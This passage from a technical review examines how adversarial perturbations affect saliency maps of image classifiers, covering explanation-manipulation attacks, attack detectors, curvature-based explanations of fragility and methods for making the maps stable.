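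The studies' findings are compatible. The predicted class's map often stays on the object after an attack, especially with methods that barely distinguish between classes, while the original class's map can change much more. The perturbation itself also causes some movement in the maps even when the predicted class stays the same, so a study needs failed attacks or random noise of the same size as a control.

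### What would happen to a FullGrad map

No published study appears to have applied FullGrad itself to successfully attacked images. *Visualizing Uncertainty* suggests in its review of earlier work that the method is valuable for identifying vulnerabilities to adversarial attacks, but this is not an experimental result. In the closest test, Srinivas and Fleuret deleted pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. That also changes the predicted class, but by visibly removing parts of the digit.

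According to the FullGrad formula, if the maps before and after the attack explain the same class and the attack stays within one linear region, every bias-gradient stays the same. For VGG-16, all 4,224 bias grids in the sum would be unchanged and only the gradient-times-input grid could differ, so the FullGrad map would barely change. Larger changes in the map for the same class would indicate that the perturbation had switched units on or off. It would take an experiment to find out how many units a typical attack switches and how much this alters the map.

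FullGrad can also explain a logit difference. Because differentiation is linear, one can subtract the full-gradients of B from those of A and then process the result into a map. Subtracting the finished maps doesn't work, because the processing has already removed the signs. In the two-pixel network, the finished maps for A and B are both $(1, 0)$, so their difference is zero everywhere, while the map made from the subtracted full-gradients is $(0, 1)$.

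### Contrastive maps and DiffGradCAM

A map that explains why a network chose one class over another is called contrastive. Nielsen and colleagues mention versions of Grad-CAM built for this purpose, and Gu and Tresp's subtraction has the same aim. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, modify Grad-CAM by replacing the logit $S_c$ with a difference:

$$\Delta^c = S_c - \beta(\text{all other logits})$$

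The rest of Grad-CAM stays the same. The baseline $\beta$ can be the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or their log-sum-exp, a smooth compromise between the two that gives the largest logits the most weight. With two classes, all three choices give $S_A - S_B$.

The mean baseline is closely related to an older idea. For $C$ classes,

$$S_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} S_j = \frac{C}{C-1}\left(S_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j} S_j\right)$$

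Shrikumar and colleagues made this correction in 2016 by subtracting the average over all classes. The two versions differ only by a constant factor, which rescaling removes.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal when there are 1,000 classes. On 5,000 ImageNet images and four ordinary networks, maps with the mean baseline were almost identical to Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. Piland and colleagues count this as an advantage, since their method can replace Grad-CAM without changing its results on ordinary networks. It is a drawback for explaining a change of class, because the new maps add almost nothing to Grad-CAM. The maximum baseline compares the predicted class with the class with the next-highest score, which may well be the original class after an attack. Its maps differed more from Grad-CAM, by 0.03 to 0.09, but the safest choice is to name both classes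 and explain their difference directly.

Like Gu and Tresp's maps, DiffGradCAM's map changes when the top two classes trade places, even if the feature maps and their derivatives stay the same. The swap reverses the difference between A and B, which flips every sign before the method discards negative values. Areas that were dark because they counted against A therefore become bright for B.

Piland and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who alters the network, not the image. They fine-tuned each network so that its Grad-CAM maps would highlight the edges of the image regardless of its content, while its predictions stayed accurate. A logit difference offers some protection against this. An attacker can add the same function $u(x)$ to every logit without changing the softmax probabilities. This adds $\nabla u$ to the gradient of each logit, but $u$ cancels when one logit is subtracted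 from another. The table gives the mean squared difference between maps from the original and manipulated networks, where lower is better. Grad-CAM++ is an earlier variant that weights each location separately.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean baseline | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum baseline | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
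| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean baseline | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

The mean baseline greatly reduced the damage on three of the four networks, but not on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ did about as well without a logit difference, and adding one improved it only slightly, so cancelling a shared term is not the only way to resist this manipulation. The results also don't show how well contrastive maps explain a successful attack on an image.

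### Detecting attacks from the maps

If attacks disturb saliency maps, a defender might use the maps to detect the attacks. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, notes that most detectors rely on a network's layers responding differently to attacked and clean images. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) looks for such differences in Grad-CAM maps. Liu and colleagues also proposed Grad-CAM as a detector, because its maps changed most in their comparison. But they measured these changes against the clean original of each attacked image, which a defender does not have. With the original, a defender could compare the two predictions and would not need the maps. A practical detector has to recognise an attack from one image, even though maps of clean images also vary widely.

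*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tested a detector of this kind, called NoiseCAM, on German traffic signs. The classifier was a small convolutional network that recognised 43 kinds of sign with an accuracy of 90.3%. NoiseCAM compares two ways of weighting a layer's feature maps $A^k$. One gives each feature map a single weight $w_k$, and the other uses the local derivative $g^k_{ij}$ at each position. Their difference gives the noise map:

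$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k - \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

This map is meant to be close to zero for an ordinary image and bright for an attacked one. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because local derivatives also differ from a channel's overall weight in clean images. The detector reduces the map to one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the median score of images with random Gaussian noise, so half of the unattacked noisy images used to set it score above it.

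The detector was barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was between 51.8% and 52.9% against fast gradient sign attacks of four strengths. Its AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random unattacked one, was 0.52 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. According to the study's abstract, the detector identified about 53% of adversarial inputs, but that figure matches its overall accuracy. It caught 45.2% of attacked images for the weakest attack and only 32.3% for the strongest, even though stronger attacks fooled the classifier more often. In a separate evaluation at a fixed threshold, the AUC was 0.392, so attacked images tended to score lower than unattacked ones.

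False alarms were frequent. The published figures fit a test set split equally between attacked and unattacked images, which implies that the detector flagged about 42% of the unattacked images in the test with the weakest attack and 26% in the test with the strongest. If one image in a thousand were attacked, the 42% rate would produce more than 900 false alarms for every real detection.

A simpler detector that used the classifier's confidence did much better, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83. It caught over 90% of the attacks at every strength, but it also flagged more than half of the unattacked images, again assuming equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more attacks. The attacks therefore did affect the network, despite NoiseCAM's poor result, but they changed its confidence far more than its maps.

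Example images from the study look much like Gu and Tresp's. After a successful attack, the NoiseCAM map still followed the shape of the sign and was only slightly dimmer and more diffuse. At the highest attack strength, the detection AUC was 0.73 to 0.76 for the best three sign classes, including "no passing", but around 0.35 or lower for the worst, including "road work".

These images are only 32 by 32 pixels and the network is shallow, which leaves little detail for a map to capture. According to the study, NoiseCAM had done better on high-resolution photographs, so its failure on traffic signs may not carry over to larger images. Even at higher resolution, an attacker who knows which saliency method the defender uses can search for a perturbation that changes the class while keeping the map close to the original. Gu and Tresp assume that the attacker does not know the method.

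## Perturbations that change the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks that alter the saliency map but not the predicted class. They worried that a doctor might take a biopsy where the map is brightest, and that a tampered scan could move that spot without changing the diagnosis.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

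For a saliency map $M(x)$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(M(x),\, M(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \arg\max_c S_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the map has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute scores and divide them by their sum, so that merely dimming the whole map doesn't count. They use three versions of $D$:

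- The top-$k$ attack lowers the share of the total score that falls on the $k$ pixels that were brightest at first.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the share that falls on a region of the attacker's choice.

The search works much like projected gradient descent. At each of 300 steps, the program moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases $D$ and clips the total perturbation to $\epsilon$. It then returns the image with the most altered map among those the classifier still assigns to the original class.

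ReLU networks put an obstacle in the way. The input-gradient is constant within a linear region, so its own derivative is zero there and the search has no slope to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus while they search,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

and then test the resulting image on the original network. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus follows ReLU.

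### One unit switching off

In the two-pixel network, the input to unit 2 is $u_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5$. At the image $(0.9, 0.69)$ this is 0.02, so the unit is barely on. Lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 each, about two and a half steps of an 8-bit pixel, gives $(0.89, 0.70)$, where $u_2 = -0.01$ and the unit is off. Logit A falls from 1.51 to 1.48 and logit B from 1.788 to 1.776, so the network still predicts class B.

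The gradient of B minus A, however, goes from $(-0.6, 2.2)$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$. The second pixel mattered most before the perturbation and the first pixel matters most after it, and the first pixel's effect has changed sign. The full-gradients of logit A jump too:

| Term of logit A | At (0.9, 0.69) | At (0.89, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel $x_1$ | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| Pixel $x_2$ | −0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bias of unit 1 | −1 | −1 |
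| Bias of unit 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.51 | 1.48 |

The terms add up to the logit in both columns, so completeness holds, but the explanation is still unstable because a unit near its threshold contributes large terms that nearly cancel. Before the perturbation, unit 2 contributes 0.9 through $x_1$, −1.38 through $x_2$ and 0.5 through its bias, which sum to 0.02. When it switches off, all three terms vanish and the logit barely changes. Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as a theorem about a method, not a hypothesis about a dataset. But it applies to each image separately and doesn't limit how much the terms can differ between neighbouring images. Weak dependence doesn't prevent the instability either, since it only keeps the full-gradients constant inside a region.

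Explanations that look further than the immediate neighbourhood barely react to the same perturbation:

| Explanation of B minus A | At (0.9, 0.69) | At (0.89, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient | (−0.6, 2.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Gradient times input | (−0.54, 1.52) | (0.36, 0.14) |
| FullGrad map | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (−0.68, 1.46) | (−0.66, 1.46) |
| Fall in B minus A when the pixel turns black | (0.28, 1.52) | (0.30, 1.53) |

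Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from the black image, and unit 2 is on along all of the first path and 98% of the second. Blacking out a pixel, a removal-based method, compares two outputs without using the slope. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) states that the stability of removal-based maps depends on how fast the model's output can change, while that of gradient maps depends on how fast its gradient can change. In a ReLU network, the gradient has jumps even though the output is continuous.

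The effect of the perturbation also depends on which output the map explains. Logit B doesn't use unit 2, so its gradient is $(2.4, 1.2)$ at both images, and an attacker trying to change the map of the predicted class would have failed. This protection comes from the network being tiny, and a large network usually wouldn't have it because most hidden units feed into every logit.

### The first attacks

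Ghorbani and colleagues ran their attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, and on CIFAR-10 with their own convolutional network, which was 73% accurate. They attacked the input-gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference image. They compared the maps before and after each attack using rank correlation, the overlap between the brightest pixels (1,000 on ImageNet, 100 on CIFAR-10) and the distance the centre of mass had moved.

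In their examples, the bright area moved from the object to parts of the photograph a person would consider irrelevant, while the predicted class stayed the same. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods on every measure, which fits the two-pixel example. As a control, they randomly moved every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$. This changed small patches of the maps but left their overall shape mostly unchanged, so the size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the attacks' effect.

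Such perturbations can also change the explanations given by influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. In a classifier that told roses from sunflowers, a perturbation of at most 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale left on average only two of the original five most influential images in the top five. After slightly larger random perturbations, the ranking of training images still had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the original.

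To explain the fragility, Ghorbani and colleagues look at the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit. For a small perturbation in a smooth network,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient map never changes, however easy its predictions are to attack. The simplest model with a changeable map is a single non-linear unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. The relative change in the derivative for pixel $i$ is then

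$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

With $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the factor $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same accumulation of tiny changes to explain attacks on the prediction. Consistent with this, the maps of CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than those of the larger ImageNet images, although the two experiments also used different networks.

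However, the one-unit model can't explain how a perturbation rearranges a map. The right-hand side of the formula doesn't depend on $i$, so every pixel's derivative changes by the same proportion, and dividing the map by its sum cancels the change. To rearrange the map, an attacker needs at least two units with different weights, as in the two-pixel network, so that a perturbation can change the balance between them.

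In the one-unit model, the direction that changes the gradient most is also the direction that changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues showed mathematically that the two directions generally differ in a two-layer network, then measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, they replaced ReLU with softplus and retrained the network before measuring. The directions were generally at right angles. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are typically within a degree or two of a right angle. It is still enough for an attacker, who only needs to change the map without changing the logit much.

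### Drawing a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice, pixel by pixel. In their best-known example, the map of an ordinary photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

They also held the prediction more firmly. Ghorbani's attacks only had to preserve the class, so the classifier's confidence could change a good deal. A changed map might then correctly reflect a changed output. To rule this out, Dombrowski and colleagues minimise

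$$\|M(x+\delta) - M^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|^2$$

where $M^t$ is the target map, $F$ is the vector of all the network's outputs and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. They too search with softplus, usually raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 as they go, and check the result on the ReLU network.

The main experiment tested six methods on a VGG-16, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each. The methods were the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. The attack altered each image so that its map would match that of a second random image. For example, a photograph of a dog might get the map of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. No image changed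 class, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. The attack on the input gradient worked comparably well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and the attack on LRP also worked on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy.

Integrated Gradients maps also changed under attack, although the method was stable in the two-pixel example and led the 2017 tests. An attacker with 500 steps and 150,528 pixel values to adjust can shift many regions along the path slightly, whereas the two-pixel perturbation shifted only one.

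These attacks need access to the network's weights, but *eXIAA* (2025) describes one that doesn't. It builds the perturbation in a single step from the explanation of an image from a runner-up class. On two ImageNet architectures, it disrupted input-gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT without significantly altering the classification. So a service that keeps its network secret but provides explanations may still give an attacker enough information to manipulate them.

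### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the manipulation geometrically. The images for which an output $g$ has the same value form a surface, and the gradient of $g$ is perpendicular to that surface at every point. If the gradient's direction changes sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface must be sharply curved there.

With two pixels, the surface of constant prediction is a line, and in the two-pixel network it has a corner where unit 2 switches. B minus A is 0.278 at both $(0.9, 0.69)$ and $(0.851, 0.688)$, so the two images have the same class probabilities. But the gradient is $(-0.6, 2.2)$ at the first and $(0.4, 0.2)$ at the second, and these directions differ by 79 degrees. The images are 0.049 apart in a straight line and 0.057 apart along the surface. In a large network, the surface can fold so much that two nearly identical images are far apart along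 it.

A ReLU corner has infinite curvature, so any useful bound needs a smooth network. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient divided by its own length. For a softplus network and two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p, p_0) \le \beta\,C\,d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest curvature between the two images and $C$ a constant that depends on the weights. Their proof has four steps:

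1. Bound the second derivatives of $g$. The slope of softplus never exceeds 1, and its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. By the chain rule, each term of the Hessian contains one such second derivative, and everything else in it is a weight or a slope. The size of the Hessian is therefore at most $\beta$ times a constant made from the sizes of the weight matrices.
2. Relate the Hessian to the bending of the surface. A small step along the surface turns $n$ by the Hessian's effect on that step, divided by the length of the gradient. The division makes sense because a steep gradient is harder to turn than a shallow one.
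3. Assume that the gradient's length is at least some $c > 0$ throughout the neighbourhood. The largest curvature is then at most $\beta$ times the constant from the first step, divided by $c$.
4. Follow the shortest path along the surface from $p_0$ to $p$. For each unit of length, $n$ turns by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$, and adding up these turns gives the bound.

The theorem explains how a map can change while the output doesn't, but can't be used to predict how much a particular network's maps will change. Its bound depends on products of weight sizes, which usually makes it very loose, and it becomes infinite as $\beta$ grows towards the ReLU case. The theorem also covers only the direction of the input-gradient. For LRP and the other rule-based methods, the link to curvature is a conjecture that the experiments support.

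### Smoothing the explanation

Since the bound shrinks with $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the map on a copy of the network in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions. In the two-pixel network this gives the following gradients of B minus A:

| Activation | At (0.9, 0.69) | At (0.89, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (−0.6, 2.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
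| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | (−0.48, 1.96) | (0.13, 0.74) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (−0.15, 1.30) | (−0.08, 1.15) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (−0.18, 1.17) | (−0.17, 1.16) |

With softplus, unit 2 switches off gradually rather than at a single point, so changing its input by 0.03 makes little difference.

For a single unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, if the noise follows a particular distribution close to normal. In deeper networks, the two methods only produce similar-looking maps. Smoothing needs much less computation because it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad repeats both for each of its 10 to 50 copies.

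Lowering $\beta$ on manipulated images restored the original maps for all six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as an attacker who knows about the smoothing could. The resulting maps resembled their targets much less, even though the perturbations were as visible as before or slightly more so. This comparison is weakened by the fact that, for most methods, the attack on the smoothed map ran for 500 steps, against 1,500 for the attack on the ordinary map. A smooth function may need fewer steps, and SmoothGrad held up about equally well against the full 1,500, so the gain is probably real, but a longer attack might reduce it.

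The drawback of smoothing is that the map now describes a different network. At $(0.9, 0.69)$ with $\beta = 1$, the smoothed two-pixel network has logits of 2.40 for A and 2.03 for B, so it predicts A, while the original network predicts B. Because the values in this network are small, $\beta = 1$ smooths it drastically, and at $\beta = 10$ it predicts B again. For real networks, Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well. On a deletion test, the smoothed maps did better than the plain gradient and about as well as SmoothGrad, so smoothing didn't obviously make them less faithful.

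### Medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues later tested the clinical worry behind the first attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They attacked ten saliency methods on retinal scans, children's chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using four convolutional networks and four transformers with accuracies between 91% and 95%. Their top-$k$ attack ran for 100 steps on 100 images per method and could change each pixel by at most 2/255. Like Ghorbani's attack, it preserves the class but not the exact output.

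The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after the attack for ResNet-50, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

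Integrated Gradients did no better than the plain gradient on skin lesions and only barely better on X-rays, so the advantage it showed in 2017 doesn't hold for every dataset. SmoothGrad was the most stable method overall for convolutional networks, which is consistent with the curvature argument.

Part of SmoothGrad's remaining instability may come from its own random noise rather than from the attack. On skin lesions with ResNet-50, its similarity hardly depended on how the image was changed. It was 0.62 under attack, 0.62 with reduced contrast, and 0.61 after either JPEG compression or speckle noise, even though the last two cut the network's accuracy from 91% to 77% and 73%, respectively. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered image would settle this.

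The comparison with natural corruption is less reassuring for the input-gradient. Reducing the contrast left accuracy at 90% but lowered the similarity to 0.36, not far above the 0.29 under attack. The contrast change was much easier to see than the attack, but a scanner setting could produce it.

Repetto and colleagues argue that SSIM is too strict, because a bright spot that moves to a neighbouring pixel still marks the same feature. They therefore propose an agreement score that averages each map over patches of 3 by 3 pixels and compares the results as probability distributions. The input-gradient scores 0.75 on skin lesions, and they conclude that the overall structure of its maps often survives. The score is too lenient to support that conclusion, because by a rough calculation two maps of independent Gaussian noise with the negative values removed would score about 0.9.

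On transformers, Repetto and colleagues tested only AttnLRP and a combination of LibraGrad with Grad-CAM++. AttnLRP was much more stable under attack. For a standard vision transformer on X-rays, its maps kept a similarity of 0.92, against 0.27 for the LibraGrad combination. LibraGrad restores completeness in the backward pass, so this is another case in which completeness didn't ensure stable maps.

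### What is known about FullGrad

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of FullGrad against attacks on the explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret did not include one in their 2019 experiments. Dombrowski tested six methods and Repetto tested ten, but neither included FullGrad. The LibraGrad combination in the medical study was not the FullGrad+ method that Mehri and colleagues used.

The formula gives some reasons to expect FullGrad to be harder to attack than the input-gradient. FullGrad adds up thousands of grids, most of them coarse, and a unit that switches on or off near the end of the network may affect many of them only slightly. Gradient times input, which Dombrowski and colleagues could manipulate arbitrarily, is only one of the 4,225 grids that FullGrad adds up for VGG-16.

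FullGrad may still be vulnerable to these perturbations. Coarseness alone protects poorly, since Grad-CAM's maps are even coarser and their similarity fell to about 0.5 in the medical study. FullGrad's rescaling can also magnify tiny changes. If the derivatives in one channel are $(0.100, 0.101, 0.100)$, the rescaled grid is $(0, 1, 0)$, and if they shift to $(0.101, 0.100, 0.100)$, it becomes $(1, 0, 0)$. Since all the grids depend on the same later layers, a perturbation that changes those layers could also move many grids in the same direction.

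A fair test would have to attack the FullGrad map itself. An existing method can do this by replacing ReLU with softplus and differentiating the finished map with respect to the pixels, while holding the outputs fixed. Reusing perturbations made for the input-gradient would be easier, but if the FullGrad map changed little, that would show only that those perturbations don't transfer to it.

### Is the map wrong, or the network fragile?

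A defender of saliency maps can reply that the map correctly reflects a difference in how the network responds to the two images. Dombrowski and colleagues raise this possibility about Ghorbani's attacks, which may have changed the network's output as well as the map. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes the related objection that the results of robustness tests using adversarial attacks depend on the model's own adversarial robustness. It proposes comparing the maps of inputs that the model treats as similar.

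By that standard, the two-pixel network treats $(0.9, 0.69)$ and $(0.89, 0.70)$ as nearly the same image. Its hidden values go from $(1.49, 0.02)$ to $(1.48, 0)$ and its logits move by at most 0.03. Only the slope changes much. Holding the output constant, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, therefore rules out only the version of the reply in which the map changed because the prediction did. The input-gradient is still correct at both images, because it is the derivative at each one. Raising $x_2$ by another 0.01 adds 0.022 to B's lead at the first image and only 0.002 at the second, which matches the two gradients.

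Even if the reply is correct, such a map describes the network only for very small changes to the input. At $(0.9, 0.69)$, unit 2 switches off once each pixel moves by 0.0067 in the right direction, which is less than two steps of an 8-bit image. Beyond that distance, the gradient no longer describes the network. A doctor who looks at a map wants to know which part of the scan led to the diagnosis, and a map that is exactly right but only for invisible changes to the scan doesn't tell her that.

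The reply also doesn't work for methods whose maps aren't simply derivatives. Guided Backpropagation, Pattern Attribution and FullGrad apply their own rules during or after the backward pass, so a sudden change in one of their maps may come from the network's slope or from the rule. In the rescaling example above, the derivatives changed by 0.001, and the rule caused the rest of the change in the map.

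Dombrowski and colleagues want a saliency map to stay stable under small perturbations only where the output stays the same, because some small perturbations change the output drastically and the map should show why. Even this requirement depends on what the map is for, since a network can give the same output for two inputs but respond quite differently to further small changes.

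## Ways to make saliency maps stable

A saliency map is stable if a small change to the image changes the map only a little. For a map $M$, the worst case near an image $x$ is

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \frac{\|M(x+\delta) - M(x)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

and a lower value means a more stable map. For the gradient of B minus A in the two-pixel network, the ratio is about 158 for the step from $(0.9, 0.69)$ to $(0.89, 0.70)$, which switches off unit 2.

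A stable map is not necessarily faithful. If a method returned the same map for every image, $L$ would be zero, but the map would tell us nothing about the network. Several of the methods below make maps somewhat more alike across images, so greater stability is of little use unless the map still reflects what the output depends on.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was the most stable method for convolutional networks in Repetto's medical study. The two-pixel network shows why averaging helps. With noise of standard deviation 0.15 on each pixel, unit 2 is on in 52.4% of the noisy copies of the first image and 48.8% of the copies of the second. The averaged gradient of B minus A therefore changes only from $(-0.12, 1.25)$ to $(-0.09, 1.18)$, and the ratio falls from 158 to 5.6.

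Those figures assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, unless the program reuses the same noise, the second pixel's score would typically vary by 0.14 between runs, twice the change that the perturbation causes.

More noise makes the map more stable but less informative. As the noise grows, the share of copies in which each unit is on approaches one half, so the averaged gradient approaches $(-0.3, 1.1)$ for every image.

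In *Rethinking Robustness*, SmoothGrad ranked second for stability but last for fidelity. The fidelity test removes random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the removed pixels' saliency scores. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had higher fidelity but were less stable. The test suits those two methods because they estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output, while SmoothGrad estimates how the output responds to small changes. The result therefore doesn't show that averaging itself made the maps less faithful.

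### Certifying individual pixels

Averaging over noise also makes it possible to prove that part of a map is stable. Take any quantity that lies between 0 and 1, and let $q(x)$ be its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. However abruptly the quantity itself jumps, its average obeys

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(q(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(q(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 0.67. Randomized smoothing, a technique for guaranteeing a classifier's predictions, relies on this fact. According to Anani and colleagues, Levine and colleagues first applied it to saliency maps in 2019, proving a lower bound on the overlap between the brightest pixels before and after a perturbation. That bound is a single number for the whole image. Anani and colleagues' 2025 method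 gives a separate guarantee for each pixel:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image with $\sigma = 0.15$ and compute the saliency map of each.
2. In every map, replace the scores of the top $K$ per cent of pixels with 1 and all other scores with 0.
3. Count how often each pixel receives a 1.
4. Certify the pixel as important if a statistical test shows that it would receive a 1 in more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all possible noisy copies. Certify it as unimportant if the same holds for 0. Otherwise, abstain.

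A certified pixel starts more than 0.67 standard deviations above the halfway point. A perturbation shorter than $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.10$ can't move it that far, so the pixel keeps its label in more than half of the noisy copies. This means no perturbation within the radius can turn an important pixel into an unimportant one, or the reverse. But a perturbation could still turn the pixel into an abstention, for example by lowering its share from 0.76 to 0.74, so Anani and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee when they say the certified label itself stays the same.

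In the two-pixel network, $K = 50$ marks one of the two pixels. At $(1, 0.5)$, unit 2 is on in 93% of the noisy copies, and when it is on, the second pixel has the larger derivative of B minus A. The method therefore certifies the second pixel as important and the first as unimportant. At $(0.9, 0.69)$, where a tiny perturbation rearranges the map, unit 2 is on in only 52% of the copies, so the method abstains on both pixels.

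The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows an attacker to change 650 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by one 8-bit step each. Repetto's attacks could change every value by two steps, which gives a perturbation of length about 3. A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold requires more copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. Even agreement among all 100 copies was not enough to certify a pixel, because a pixel whose true share is exactly 95% would receive the same label in every copy with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, which exceeds the method's error limit of 0.1%.

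The guarantee also covers only the averaged black-and-white map, not the map of the original image. It doesn't cover the sizes of the scores or the classifier's prediction. A certified pixel may still have no influence on the output.

Anani and colleagues compared twelve saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers. When the methods scored the input pixels directly, the gradient-based ones other than layer-wise relevance propagation had almost no certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which measures the class score on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, offered the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the most certified pixels, but their maps were nearly constant grids. On composites of four photographs, they located the photograph of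 the right class no better than chance. Deleting their certified pixels still made the classifier's confidence fall steeply, which Anani and colleagues attribute to damage from the grid of holes.

The study did not include FullGrad. The procedure needs only a program that computes the map, so it would work for FullGrad, but it would require computing 100 maps per image.

### Training with a high learning rate

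Dombrowski's curvature bound suggests changing the network rather than the map. One way is to penalise large input-gradients during training, but this makes training about four times slower. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose raising the learning rate $\eta$, the size of each training step, instead.

Their argument has two parts. If the loss curves too sharply as a function of the weights, large training steps overshoot, so training can settle only where the curvature is low. For a squared-error loss, the total curvature there is at most $2/\eta$. The second part connects weights to pixels. The first layer multiplies one by the other, so a small change to the image affects that layer in the same way as some small change to its weights. A network that responds weakly to changes in its weights must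 therefore also respond weakly to changes in the image. Together these give

$$\text{largest curvature with respect to the pixels} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c\,\eta}$$

where $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and activations. Raising $\eta$ lowers this ceiling if $c$ doesn't fall. But a lower ceiling doesn't prove that the curvature itself is lower. The published proof also assumes that the gap between the two shrinks as $\eta$ grows, which works against the conclusion. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

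Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They searched for perturbations that changed the direction of the input gradient as much as possible while keeping the outputs similar. Their sensitivity score is roughly $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps, so 0.61 corresponds to about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

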